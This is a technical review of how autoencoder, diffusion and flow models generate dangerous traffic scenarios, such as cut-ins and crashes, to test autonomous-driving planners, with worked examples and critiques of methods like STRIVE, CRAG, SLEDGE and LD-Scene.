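An engineer can make a cut-in faster by raising the latent variable that mostly encodes speed, but no single variable controls how dangerous the cut-in is, because danger also depends on the ego vehicle's speed, the gap between the cars and the planner's reaction. Finding dangerous cases by chance is slow. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021), a simple planner crashed in 1.2% of recorded eight-second scenes, even though the researchers had selected scenes that seemed likely to lead to a crash. At that rate, a tester needs about 83 simulations per crash. Searching the latent space can raise the rate a lot, but it may also produce crashes that no real driver would cause or that no planner could avoid.

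### Blending safe drives with crashes

The simplest approach treats a near miss as something between an uneventful drive and a crash. Ding, Xu and Zhao (2019), in *CMTS*, encode two-car encounters of both kinds with one VAE and mix their latent vectors:

z = λ z_safe + (1 − λ) z_crash

During training, λ is drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each pair. To generate scenarios, it is set to 0.3, so the crash contributes 70% of the mixture. Suppose the safe drive has mean 1 and the crash has mean −1 in one latent dimension, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. The mixture then has mean −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.38. It varies less than either original because averaging two independent random numbers cancels part of the noise.

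A mixture has no matching recording, so the model can't calculate the usual reconstruction error for it. Ding and colleagues instead decode the mixed vector, encode the result, and penalize the difference between the new vector and the mixed one. This encourages the decoder to turn different mixtures into different trajectories, but it doesn't make the trajectories realistic.

Mixing two encounters from different places would also mix their roads. The model therefore treats the map as a "style", much as image software treats an artist's manner when it repaints a photograph. It replaces the mean and spread of the trajectory's features with values calculated from a map, so the mixture can follow either road.

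Ding and colleagues created the crashes artificially by shifting trajectories from Argoverse, a public driving dataset, so that the two vehicles met at a chosen point. The vehicles therefore make no attempt to avoid each other, although real drivers often would.

To measure variety, Ding and colleagues used a clustering method that determines the number of clusters automatically. It found 64 clusters in the original recordings, 76 in the crash set and 71 in the CMTS scenarios. The recordings and the CMTS scenarios combined had 127 clusters, so the two sets overlap little. But Ding and colleagues did not count the clusters in the recordings and the crash set combined, and many of the new clusters may resemble the artificial crashes. They also write that CMTS produced more clusters than the crash set, but by their own figures it produced fewer.

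Three trajectory-prediction models made errors 11 to 16% smaller when trained on the CMTS data than when trained on the original recordings. This is some evidence that the mixtures are useful for training, but Ding and colleagues did not test a planner with them or apply physical constraints to the trajectories.

### STRIVE's traffic model

STRIVE, the method of Rempe and colleagues, needs no crash data. It starts from a recorded scene and changes the latent vectors of the surrounding vehicles until one of them hits the ego vehicle.

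These latent vectors belong to a conditional VAE that predicts traffic and closely resembles TrafficSim. Rempe and colleagues trained it on cars and trucks from the driving dataset nuScenes. The model receives two seconds of past motion and generates the next six, in steps of half a second. It also receives each vehicle's size and type, and a map image that extends 60 meters ahead of the vehicle, 17 meters behind it and 38.5 meters to each side.

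A graph network outputs a prior for each vehicle's 32-number latent vector, so a scene with ten vehicles has 320 latent numbers. The decoder then generates the vehicles' future motion one step at a time, outputting a forward acceleration and a turning acceleration for each vehicle. A kinematic bicycle model converts these into the vehicle's next position, heading and speed.

The bicycle model matters because the search may move a latent vector into a region the decoder wasn't trained on. Even there, STRIVE's decoder produces a path that a steered vehicle could follow, though the bicycle model alone doesn't limit how hard the vehicle accelerates or turns.

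The training loss is

loss = reconstruction error + 0.004 × KL + collision penalties

To calculate the penalty for collisions between vehicles, the model covers each vehicle with five discs. If the closest discs of two vehicles have radii totaling 2 meters and centers 1.5 meters apart, the penalty is 1 − 1.5/2 = 0.25. It falls to zero once the discs no longer overlap. Rempe and colleagues also penalize the car that made the recording if it partly leaves the drivable area. They don't apply this penalty to other vehicles, because many of them drive outside the annotated map.

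The reconstruction error uses latent vectors from the posterior, while the collision penalties use vectors from the prior. The penalties therefore act on the kind of traffic the model generates when it has no recorded future to encode.

### Steering traffic into the planner

To begin a search, the encoder converts the recorded future into latent vectors, and 175 optimization steps adjust the vectors until the decoded trajectories match the recording. Each round then decodes the vectors and passes the other vehicles' trajectories to the planner, which drives through the scene. The algorithm calculates how far the result is from a crash and changes the vectors slightly to bring the result closer to one. A search with ten vehicles takes six to seven minutes.

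To choose the changes, the algorithm needs a gradient showing how the planner's path would respond to them, but most practical planners are black boxes that don't provide one. Running the planner again after each small change gives an estimate, but Rempe and colleagues found this about 40 times slower, taking several hours per scenario.

STRIVE instead gives the planner's car a latent vector of its own, so that the decoder predicts the car's path along with the others. In every round, the algorithm adjusts this vector to reduce

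match loss = ‖predicted path − planner's actual path‖² − α ln p(z_planner)

The last term keeps the vector likely under the prior. Its weight α is 0.00001, so accuracy dominates. The decoder's copy of the planner provides the gradients, and the search keeps correcting the copy to match the real planner. At the end of the searches, the copy's position error was 1.23 meters for a planner that reacts to traffic, while a car is about 4.1 meters long.

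The other vehicles' latent vectors change to reduce a sum of four terms:

attack loss = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

L_adv pulls vehicles toward the ego vehicle. It adds up the squared distance d² between each vehicle and the ego vehicle at each moment, multiplied by a weight

δ = exp(−d) / (sum of exp(−d) over all vehicles and moments)

which is largest for the vehicle and moment closest to a collision. L_prior penalizes latent vectors that are unlikely under the prior. It multiplies each vehicle's penalty by γ, which is 1 minus the sum of that vehicle's δ weights. The table shows invented distances for three cars at a single moment.

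| Car | Distance to ego vehicle | δ (pull toward ego vehicle) | γ (strength of prior) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 m | 0.879 | 0.121 |
| B | 8 m | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| C | 12 m | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Car A is the likely attacker. It gets most of the pull and only an eighth of the normal penalty for unlikely behavior, while car C behaves almost as the traffic model predicts. Rempe and colleagues reduced the attacker's penalty because nuScenes contains no collisions, so the model assigns low probability to behavior that would cause one. They found it difficult to produce a crash with a strong prior on every vehicle. γ sets the penalty weight between a preset minimum and maximum.

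The attacker doesn't have to be chosen in advance and can change during the search. If car B gets closer to the ego vehicle than car A, the exemption passes to car B.

L_init keeps each latent vector near its starting value, since the recorded scene was realistic, and uses the same γ weights. L_coll penalizes the other vehicles for hitting each other or leaving the road. The algorithm also sets δ to zero for any vehicle behind the ego vehicle, because otherwise it could often succeed by having another vehicle rear-end the ego vehicle.

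The exemption weakens the case that the scenario is realistic. A learned prior should keep the scenario close to real driving, but it has the least influence on the vehicle that causes the crash, where realism matters most. The bicycle model still rules out sideways jumps, but it allows a car to turn deliberately into oncoming traffic.

### Discarding crashes nobody could avoid

Some of the resulting crashes are useless for testing because no planner could avoid them, such as when several cars squeeze the ego vehicle from all sides. STRIVE therefore runs a second optimization, which holds the other vehicles to their trajectories from the attack and changes the planner's latent vector until the decoded path avoids every collision and remains likely under the prior. If it finds no such path, Rempe and colleagues discard the scenario.

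This check can be wrong in both directions. The optimization uses the whole scenario, including the attacker's future path, while a planner must react as events unfold, so an escape path may require braking before there is any sign of danger. The optimization also searches for paths that are likely under a model of ordinary traffic, so it may miss an escape that needs an emergency stop.

### Results with two planners

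Rempe and colleagues began with 1,200 recorded scenes and kept only those that seemed likely to produce a useful crash, which left fewer than 500. They attacked two planners. One, called Replay, repeats the recorded path and never reacts. The other follows fixed rules, replans five times a second, and can't change lanes.

STRIVE caused a crash in 43.7% of the scenes for Replay and in 27.4% for the rule-based planner, which crashed in 1.2% of the unmodified scenes. The second optimization found a way to avoid the crash in 82.4% of the Replay crashes and 86.8% of the rule-based planner's. About 24% of the searches against the rule-based planner therefore produced an avoidable crash, roughly 20 times its crash rate in the unmodified scenes.

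Rempe and colleagues built a baseline without the learned traffic model to measure how much the model contributes. The baseline picks one attacker in advance and optimizes that car's accelerations directly through the bicycle model. The comparison uses only Replay and only scenes where both methods caused a crash.

| Measure | Baseline | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
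| Attackers that hit the non-drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to nearest recorded trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Unlikelihood under the learned prior | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Crashes with an escape | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE does better than the baseline on every measure. The fourth row is weak evidence of this, because its measure relies on the same prior that STRIVE's search uses and the baseline's does not. The accelerations and the distances to recorded trajectories don't depend on that prior. But more than a tenth of STRIVE's attackers left the road, and the comparison doesn't show how close either method comes to real traffic.

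Grouping the crashes by the attacker's position and direction at impact also exposed a weakness of the rule-based planner. Head-on crashes were the most common type, probably because neither planner can swerve into another lane. The replay planner was much more vulnerable to cars cutting in front of it, which the rule-based planner could often avoid because it reacts to them. Gong and colleagues later used STRIVE as a baseline for their Conditional Flow-VAE.

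### Tuning a planner on generated crashes

Rempe and colleagues then used the scenarios to improve the rule-based planner. They tried many combinations of its settings, such as maximum speed and acceleration, and kept the one with the fewest crashes. The table shows crash rates on scenes not used for tuning.

| Tuning | Ordinary scenes | Generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenes only | 4.6% | 68.6% |
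| Ordinary and generated scenes | 6.0% | 51.4% |
| Separate settings for danger | 4.6% | 54.3% |

Tuning one set of settings on both ordinary and generated scenes greatly reduced crashes in the generated scenes but made ordinary driving worse. Results were 1.4 percentage points worse on ordinary scenes and 17.2 points better on generated ones, so the tuning helps overall only if scenes like the generated ones make up more than about 7.5% of driving. Near-crashes make up a far smaller share of real traffic.

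The planner did better with a second group of settings for dangerous situations. A small network chooses between the two groups based on the last two seconds of traffic. An idealized version that always switched two seconds before the expected crash had exactly the same crash rates, so better detection of danger would not have helped. In most head-on and rear-end scenarios, the planner crashed with every setting that Rempe and colleagues tried. It needs the ability to change lanes, which tuning cannot provide.

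### A latent space made only of crashes

STRIVE's latent space represents ordinary traffic, and its search has to leave the familiar part of that space to cause a crash. *Controllable risk scenario generation from human crash data for autonomous vehicle testing* (December 2025) presents CRAG, which trains a separate VAE only on crashes. The crashes in the experiments are synthetic, despite the title. For one-way traffic, the researchers took cars changing lanes in the highD drone recordings and placed them next to vehicles recorded at other times. For intersections, they ran a traffic prediction model until its vehicles collided. Each setting has 21,000 crash states, divided equally into frontal impacts, left sideswipes and right sideswipes.

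CRAG's crash VAE encodes a single moment rather than a whole trajectory. Its input is seven numbers: the other vehicle's relative position (two numbers), relative heading (two), relative speed, and the speeds of both vehicles. It compresses these to five latent numbers, and the three crash types form separate clusters in this latent space. CRAG uses the latent space to measure how closely a situation resembles a given type of crash, and doesn't use the VAE's decoder to generate scenarios.

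A second network, which has learned from normal driving, predicts how the traffic will move. CRAG encodes the predicted final positions of the ego vehicle and each nearby vehicle. If one pair is close enough to the desired crash cluster, CRAG selects that vehicle and reduces

loss = ½ ‖μ − μ_k‖² − w ln p_k

where μ is the encoded state, μ_k is the center of cluster k, and p_k is the estimated probability that the state belongs to that cluster. Suppose the state lies 1 unit from the desired center and 2 and 3 units from the others. Then p_k is 0.81, and moving away from the other clusters would raise it further.

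CRAG changes the weights of the traffic predictor rather than a latent vector. It does this in 30 small steps, then uses the modified predictor to drive the other vehicle. Because the steps are small, the network should retain most of its knowledge of normal driving, and the transition from safe to dangerous should be gradual.

The researchers compared CRAG with a baseline that picks the most dangerous of the predictor's few likely futures. The table gives the share of simulations that ended in any crash and the share that ended in a crash of the requested type.

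| Setting and requested type | Any crash, baseline | Any crash, CRAG | Requested type, baseline | Requested type, CRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way, left sideswipe | 1.7% | 20.0% | 1.2% | 14.7% |
| One-way, right sideswipe | 2.9% | 15.0% | 0.7% | 11.0% |
| One-way, frontal | 4.5% | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Intersection, left sideswipe | 5.2% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 5.7% |
| Intersection, right sideswipe | 4.6% | 11.3% | 1.4% | 5.9% |
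| Intersection, frontal | 5.6% | 19.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% |

CRAG caused more crashes than the baseline in every case. On one-way roads, most crashes in the sideswipe tests were of the requested type, but in the frontal-impact tests more than nine in ten were of another type. At intersections, CRAG produced the requested type more often than the baseline did, but most of its crashes were of other types.

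On 11 of 12 fidelity measures, the vehicles' relative positions at impact were closer to the crash data with CRAG than with the baseline. In left sideswipes on one-way roads, for example, the KL divergence for the distance along the road fell from 17.4 to 0.5. These results show that the method reaches its target distribution, but they can't show that the crashes resemble real accidents, because the target is synthetic.

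The evidence for diversity consists of plots and examples, with no numerical measure. The examples include crashes at different places on the map and a car that cuts in too close for the ego vehicle to brake in time. The researchers plan to use realistic accident data in later work, which would test the idea much better.

### Genetic search for difficult roads

*Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) also searches the latent space, but with a genetic algorithm, which doesn't need gradients. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate tests, combines and randomly changes the best ones, and repeats the process with the survivors. It needs only a score for each test, so the driving system can be a black box. The method, RILaST, varies the shape of an empty road instead of the traffic. In a second experiment,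 it varies obstacles for a drone.

RILaST represents a road as a list of 17 curvature values. The VAE's purpose is to rearrange this space so that most points are valid, difficult roads. It doesn't compress the roads, since its latent vector also has 17 numbers. Humeniuk and Khomh trained it on 10,000 roads that an earlier genetic algorithm had selected for sharp bends, a criterion that needs no simulation. The main search decodes each latent vector into a road, has a lane-keeping system drive it in a simulator, and scores the road by how far the car leaves its lane. A test counts as a failure if more than 85% of the car is outside the lane.

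In two hours of simulation, this search found 4.14 times as many failures as the best search over the original 17 curvature values. Most of the gain came from the training data. A VAE trained on random valid roads found only 71% more failures than the search over curvature values, and training on the preselected roads instead increased that number by a further factor of 2.4. In the drone experiment, a VAE trained on random tests gave no clear advantage.

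However, knowing that sharp bends are difficult doesn't explain the whole gain. An existing tool that used the same criterion to filter roads during the search found only a third as many failures as RILaST. The failures RILaST found in the driving experiment were about as varied as those from random search. But the experiment had no other road users, so it is unclear whether the same benefit would appear for cut-ins, where difficulty depends on timing as well as shape.

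### Gradient search for misread traffic signs

When the system under test is itself a neural network, the search can use exact gradients. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (2025), Speth, Jasper and colleagues tested classifiers that recognize German traffic signs from images. They trained a conditional VAE with a 16-number latent vector for properties such as brightness and size. A separate label determines the type of sign, so the correct answer for each generated image is known in advance.

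The search draws a random latent vector and changes it in 20 steps, each making the classifier's answer worse. No number in the vector may move more than 0.5 from its starting value. This limit should keep the image close to one the decoder could have produced without the search.

| Classifier | Failures, random sampling | Failures, gradient search | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, ordinary network | 7.78% | 75.87% | 10 times |
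| Traffic signs, more accurate network | 1.74% | 44.17% | 25 times |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary network | 0.21% | 14.73% | 70 times |
| Handwritten digits, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.86% | 75 times |

The largest gain over random sampling is 75 times, for handwritten digits, and the best result for traffic signs is 25 times. The gains are largest where random sampling finds almost nothing, because a small baseline makes the ratio large. The failure rates are more informative, and the search made the better sign classifier fail on nearly half the images. Some of these failures may come from images that the decoder spoiled rather than from classifier mistakes, as Speth and colleagues note that vectors far from the center can decode to unrealistic images.

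They also clustered the failures in the latent space to find their causes. To test the method, they deliberately mislabeled images with bright edges while training a classifier. One cluster of its failures lay 0.41 from the latent position of such images, while every cluster for a classifier trained without the mislabeling was more than 1.09 away. An engineer could use the same method to trace thousands of dangerous cut-ins to a few faults to fix.

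### Real drivers are not adversaries

Drivers who cut in dangerously have usually misjudged the gap or failed to look, whereas a search algorithm repeatedly adjusts a car's path against the planner's response until the car hits the planner's vehicle. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that many methods optimize only for crashes, without checking whether a crash is informative or even avoidable. They also warn that heavy use of extreme cases can make a driving system worse in normal traffic, as happened when Rempe and colleagues tuned their planner with one set of settings.

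The frequency of crashes found by optimization also doesn't show how likely they are on real roads. STRIVE's crash rate of 27.4% measures how often the search succeeds, and it would be just as high if each situation occurred once in a billion miles. Kayatas and colleagues' warning about overestimated failure rates therefore applies strongly here.

One reply is that the reason a car cuts in doesn't matter when testing a planner. A distracted driver and an optimizer may produce the same path, and a planner that can't handle it has a fault in either case. STRIVE showed that the rule-based planner needed to be able to change lanes, and that finding doesn't depend on how common head-on attacks are. This is a good defense of using optimized scenarios to find faults, but deciding which faults to fix first also depends on how often the scenarios occur.

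The probabilities can be recovered if the tester samples dangerous scenarios from a known distribution instead of optimizing them. Suppose danger begins where one latent number exceeds 3, and the number follows the standard bell curve in real traffic. Only 0.135% of ordinary draws are dangerous. If the tester draws from a bell curve centered at 3 instead, half the draws are dangerous, and each one gets a weight equal to its real probability density divided by the density used for sampling:

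weight = exp(4.5 − 3z)

For z = 3.5, the weight is 0.0025. Adding up the weights of the dangerous draws and dividing by the total number of draws gives an estimate of the true probability, 0.135%. With 1,000 draws, this technique, called importance sampling, has a typical error of about 6% of the true value, compared with 86% for ordinary sampling.

STRIVE can't use these weights directly because it optimizes latent vectors step by step instead of sampling them from a known distribution. The weights would also be only as accurate as the prior. A traffic model trained without crashes has little basis for estimating how rare they are, and the latent vectors of dangerous driving lie where it had the least training data.

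### Keeping scenarios solvable

ScenePilot, by Ruan and colleagues, addresses solvability without a latent space. It controls the other vehicles with a network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. One signal estimates how close the tested system is to a crash, and another scores whether a crash is still physically avoidable. The network learns to maximize the first while keeping the second above a threshold. Ruan and colleagues vary the threshold during training because a fixed physical limit can cause a generator to produce only extreme maneuvers.

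ScenePilot's physical score starts from braking distances. Suppose the ego vehicle is traveling at 30 m/s when a car cuts in at 25 m/s and then brakes hard, and both can brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 56 meters to stop and the other car needs 39, so if the gap is below 17 meters, the ego vehicle can't avoid a crash by braking alone. Since steering may still prevent the crash, the score then adds how far the vehicles could move apart sideways in the time available.

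STRIVE tests solvability once, after the attack, by searching for a complete escape path. ScenePilot uses a formula to test solvability at every step, so it can steer the other vehicles away from an unavoidable crash. In SafeBench, a set of simulated driving tests, ScenePilot raised collision rates by 6.2 percentage points while keeping the scenarios physically valid. Further training on its scenarios reduced the tested systems' crash rates.

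The formula assumes that the ego vehicle reacts instantly and brakes as hard as possible. A system that needs half a second to react travels another 15 meters at 30 m/s, so in the example it needs a gap of 32 meters instead of 17. ScenePilot would count a cut-in at 20 meters as avoidable, but no system with that delay could avoid the crash by braking.

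## Diffusion and flow models trained on latent vectors

STRIVE runs a separate optimization for each dangerous scenario, which takes several minutes, and its learned prior constrains the attacking car less than the others. A generator trained on latent vectors from real driving could produce new ones directly, as Volvo's latent GAN did for cut-ins. Newer systems replace the GAN in Volvo's design with a diffusion or flow model. *CCFM* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenarios, calls these two the dominant baseline in its field.

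### Training in two stages

In the first stage, researchers train an autoencoder, usually a VAE with a small KL weight β, then freeze its weights and encode every recording. In the second stage, they train another network to generate vectors like the encoded ones, and the decoder turns the generated vectors into traffic.

This second network learns the distribution of the encoded data, whatever its shape, so a mismatch between that distribution and the VAE's prior matters much less.

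A diffusion model learns by repairing vectors that the training procedure has damaged with noise. The damage happens in small steps:

z_k = √(1 − n_k) z_{k−1} + √n_k ε

Here z₀ is an encoded cut-in, n_k is the share of noise that step k adds, and ε is a draw from the standard bell curve. Many steps combine into a single formula,

z_k = √a_k z₀ + √(1 − a_k) ε

where a_k is the product of (1 − n) over all the steps up to k. It falls from nearly 1 toward 0, at which point only noise is left. Suppose one latent number is 1.2, a_k is 0.64 and ε is −0.5. The noisy value is 0.8 × 1.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

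The network receives the noisy vector, the step number and any context c, such as the map and the vehicles' past motion. It predicts the noise, and training minimizes

denoising loss = E[‖ε − ε_θ(z_k, k, c)‖²]

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. If it predicts −0.4 in the example, the loss for that number is 0.01, and solving the formula for z₀ gives an estimate of (0.66 + 0.24) / 0.8 = 1.125.

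Generation starts from pure noise and repeats this estimate many times, each time mixing back a smaller amount of the predicted noise. If a is 0.81 at the next step, the value moves from 0.66 to 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.436 × 0.4 = 0.84, closer to the original 1.2. DDIM, a common sampling method, can skip some steps to make generation faster.

### Flow matching

A flow model learns a velocity instead of a noise estimate. Training pairs a starting vector z₀, often pure noise, with an encoded vector z₁ and picks a random point on the straight line between them:

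z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t z₁

flow-matching loss = E[‖(z₁ − z₀) − v(z_t, t)‖²]

The network v must predict the direction and length of the line from a single point on it. If a latent number goes from 0.2 to 1.4, the point at t = 0.25 is 0.5 and the correct velocity is 1.2 (1.4 − 0.2). The sampler generates a latent vector by starting at some z₀ and following the predicted velocity until t = 1.

One step would be enough if the lines never crossed, but lines from different pairs do. Suppose one pair goes from −1 to 1 and another from 1 to −1. Both are at 0 when t = 0.5, with velocities of 2 and −2, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0. The learned paths therefore bend away from the straight lines, and the sampler needs several steps to follow them accurately. *CCFM* still describes flow matching as more efficient than diffusion. *RiskFlow* (2026) aims to generate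 safety-critical traffic in a single step, because diffusion's repeated sampling is slow and accumulates errors.

Flow matching also allows any starting distribution, so the latent vectors at t = 0 can represent ordinary driving and those at t = 1 dangerous driving.

### Why the autoencoder stays frozen

Gong and colleagues, at the self-driving company Waabi, tried training the VAE and flow model of their Conditional Flow-VAE together. Training was often unstable because the VAE's prior and posterior shifted a great deal early on, while the flow model was already learning a path from one to the other. Freezing the VAE before training the flow model keeps both distributions fixed.

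Joint training also allows a shortcut if the denoising loss can adjust the encoder. If the encoder gave every cut-in the latent value 1, the network could calculate the noise exactly, as (z_k − √a_k) / √(1 − a_k), and the denoising loss would be zero. The decoder could then no longer tell the cut-ins apart, so the reconstruction loss would pull the encoder in the opposite direction. Freezing the autoencoder removes this conflict, but its errors remain, as in the Volvo design.

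### SLEDGE: a scene as a latent image

Most of the models so far take the road as given or leave it out. *SLEDGE* (Chitta, Dauner and Geiger, 2024) generates roads and traffic together. Its scenes cover 64 by 64 meters around the ego vehicle and contain lanes, traffic lights, vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles. The encoder takes an image of the scene from above, with 12 channels that hold directions and speeds instead of colors.

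The encoder compresses this image into a rasterized latent map, a grid of 8 by 8 cells with 64 numbers in each. Half of the numbers describe the lanes and the other half describe everything else, so a tester can keep a real road and generate only its traffic. The decoder outputs each lane as 20 points and each vehicle as a box, because a simulator needs objects instead of pixels.

Chitta and colleagues trained the model on 450,000 moments from nuPlan, a dataset with 1,300 hours of driving in four cities. To test the second stage, they gave the same decoder latent vectors sampled either from the autoencoder alone or from a diffusion model. With the autoencoder alone, about 10% of the generated lane layouts resembled real ones, and 16% of the real ones resembled a generated one. A diffusion model raised these shares to 33% and 36%, and a larger one with about six times the computing reached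 42% on both. Since the decoder was the same, the improvement must come from better latent vectors.

SLEDGE builds longer routes by generating one square after another, each consistent with the edge of the last. Chitta and colleagues used it to test PDM-Closed, the planner that won the 2023 nuPlan challenge. On real roads, generated traffic was about as hard as recorded traffic. The planner failed 7% of 100-meter routes with generated traffic and 6% with recorded traffic, and about a quarter of 500-meter routes with either. It failed the long routes mainly because it can't change lanes or overtake, a limitation it shares with the rule-based planner in STRIVE.

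The planner failed 22% of the easy 100-meter routes on generated roads, three times the rate on real roads. Yet the generated routes had fewer turns on average (0.61 against 0.89) and fewer other road users (27 against 45). Some failures may therefore come from flaws in the generated roads rather than difficult driving. The planner failed 49% of routes in the hardest setting, which used 500-meter generated routes with many turns and dense traffic.

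SLEDGE generates only the starting scene. The other cars then follow their lane centers and adjust their speed to the car in front by a fixed formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, so SLEDGE can't produce a highway cut-in.

### Scenario Dreamer: a vector for every lane and vehicle

Much of a top-down image shows empty road or no road, and processing those areas takes computation. *Scenario Dreamer* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2025) replaces the image with a separate latent vector for each lane and each road user. A VAE with a small β learns these vectors, and a transformer-based diffusion model generates new sets of them in 100 steps. A tester can set the number of lanes and vehicles directly.

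Unlike images, sets have no natural order, so under heavy noise it is ambiguous which lane the network should turn each vector into. Rowe and colleagues sort the vectors by position and give the network each one's place in the order. Without the sorting, the distance between generated and real lane layouts rose from 1.05 to 1.36.

They compared their model with SLEDGE on nuPlan, after retraining SLEDGE from its published code:

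| Model | Parameters | Time per scene | Diffusion training (GPU hours) | Distance from real lane layouts | Vehicle collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLEDGE, largest | 769 million | 0.67 s | 960 | 1.44 | 21.2% |
| Scenario Dreamer, base | 377 million | 0.09 s | 96 | 1.05 | 11.9% |
| Scenario Dreamer, large | 679 million | 0.16 s | 256 | 0.67 | 9.3% |

The retrained SLEDGE did worse than Chitta and colleagues had reported, but the large Scenario Dreamer model also beat the published SLEDGE figures. The last column gives the rate of overlapping vehicles in the starting scene. Even the best rate is far too high for a simulator, so a tester would have to discard many scenes. On the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, the large model's rate was 4.8%.

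Scenario Dreamer replaces SLEDGE's fixed driving rules with a transformer trained on real driving, which a tester can adjust to make collisions with the ego vehicle more likely. Rowe and colleagues used it to test a planner trained by reinforcement learning on 100 Waymo scenes. With reactive traffic on routes of about 55 meters, the planner completed 59.4% of real test scenes and 59.8% of generated ones. Success fell to 38.2% on 100-meter generated routes and to 32.1% when the traffic was also adversarial. The close match at 55 meters is encouraging, but a planner that fails four in ten ordinary scenes would probably fail many flawed generated scenes for the same reasons.

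Rowe and colleagues also report that generated traffic lights sometimes contradict each other and that the model generates lane centerlines but no road edges or crosswalks.

### ScenarioControl: requests in words or pictures

*ScenarioControl* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a text prompt or a dashcam image as an input to this kind of model. Its training data include about 500,000 captions that a vision-language model wrote for top-down images of nuPlan scenes.

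To make the model follow a request more closely, they use classifier-free guidance. During training, the request is sometimes left out, so one network learns to predict the noise with it and without it. Generation exaggerates the difference:

ε = ε_without + w (ε_with − ε_without)

If the model predicts 0.3 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a guidance weight w of 2 gives 0.3 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.7. A larger weight moves the scene further toward what the prompt describes.

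Gao and colleagues measured how well their model placed vehicles where the original scene had them, within 1, 2 and 3 meters. On 14,688 Waymo scenarios with a given road, it had an average precision of 26.8%, against 5.5% for TrafficGen, an older model that places vehicles without a prompt. Much of that gap comes from the extra information in the prompt. On nuPlan, the model scored higher with a picture than with a text prompt (33.5% against 23.4%), as one would expect, because a picture gives the position of every visible car.

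Requests can also lead the model to place several cars in the same plausible spot. Gao and colleagues therefore decode the partly denoised vectors during training and penalize overlapping boxes. They give the penalty more weight in the late denoising steps, where the decoded scene is meaningful. In a test on part of the data, this lowered the share of scenes with a collision from 19.8% to 14.1%.

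The prompt controls only the starting layout. A tester can ask for a car in the next lane, but a separate behavior model determines whether it cuts in.

### Diffusion on STRIVE's latent space

Two models from May 2025 generate the motion itself. *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao et al., 2025) and *LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie et al., 2025) both freeze STRIVE's VAE and train a diffusion model on its latent vectors. The context c is the output of STRIVE's prior network. Training took six hours on four consumer graphics cards.

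Without guidance, the LD-Scene model caused a crash with the ego vehicle in 1.26% of scenarios. To raise this rate, the sampler adjusts the latent vectors at each of its 20 denoising steps. The frozen decoder turns the current vectors into trajectories. An objective scores these for how close the attacker comes to the ego vehicle, for other collisions and for leaving the road, and the gradient of the score determines the adjustment. STRIVE also follows a gradient through the decoder, but in LD-Scene the diffusion model pulls the vectors back toward realistic driving after every adjustment.

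The earlier model's formula for the attacker seems incomplete. It sums min(0, d − p), where d is the distance to the ego vehicle and p is a collision threshold. Each term is zero whenever d is larger than p, so the formula can't draw a distant attacker toward the ego vehicle. Either the threshold is large or the program differs from the formula.

LD-Scene uses GPT-4o to write code for the attacker's part of the objective from a user's typed request, such as a car that overtakes and hits the ego vehicle. A second prompt repairs errors in the code. Words such as "aggressive" or "gentle" in the request set the weights. The crash rate rose from 30.6% with weak requests to 40.8% with medium ones. Strong requests did not raise it further (39.3%), but they produced harsher acceleration, and the attacker left the road more often.

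Both models used an attacker chosen in advance, usually the car nearest the ego vehicle, and a rule-based planner to drive the ego vehicle. The baselines were STRIVE and AdvSim, which optimizes an attacker's accelerations directly.

| Measure | AdvSim | STRIVE | Guided latent diffusion | LD-Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker hits ego vehicle | 24.7% | 22.7% | 38.2% | 40.8% |
| Attacker leaves the road | 15.6% | 18.9% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
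| Attacker hits a third vehicle | 0.6% | 0.9% | 5.7% | 4.9% |
| Generation time | 338 s | 610 s | 172 s | 229 s |

The diffusion models caused more crashes in less time and kept the attacker on the road more often. But their attackers hit third vehicles five to six times as often as STRIVE's. The unguided LD-Scene model had an even higher rate, 6.1%, so guidance is not the cause. The diffusion model itself seems to coordinate neighboring cars less well than STRIVE's search, which penalizes such collisions.

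This comparison may also put STRIVE at a disadvantage, because the original method can switch attackers during the search, while the shared procedure picks one beforehand. Neither diffusion study repeats STRIVE's check that the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash.

### Changing the generator with rewards

Guidance steers each sample without changing the diffusion model's weights, whereas Xiao, Erden and Wang (2025), in *Controllable Latent Diffusion for Traffic Simulation*, update the weights with reinforcement learning. They first train a VAE and a diffusion model on nuScenes, then decode generated trajectories and give a reward of −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They aim to generate well-behaved traffic rather than adversarial traffic.

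The rewards cut the share of scenarios with a collision from 48.3% to 22.6%, and the share with a car off the road from 45.0% to 13.6%. But the distance between generated and real accelerations and jerks almost doubled, from 0.350 to 0.655, because the model learned to avoid collisions partly by driving in a way that people don't. Training a generator to satisfy a rule, whether safe or dangerous, can change other aspects of its driving, so those need to be checked too.

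### Principal components instead of an autoencoder

*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) uses principal component analysis instead of a neural network for the first stage. It compresses each vehicle's planned accelerations and turning rates. Eight seconds of these at ten steps a second make 160 numbers, which the method reduces to 32. Principal components need no careful training, and a single matrix multiplication restores the actions, which a simple vehicle model then turns into positions. Phoolari and colleagues did not build a version with a learned autoencoder, so it is unknown whether one would work better.

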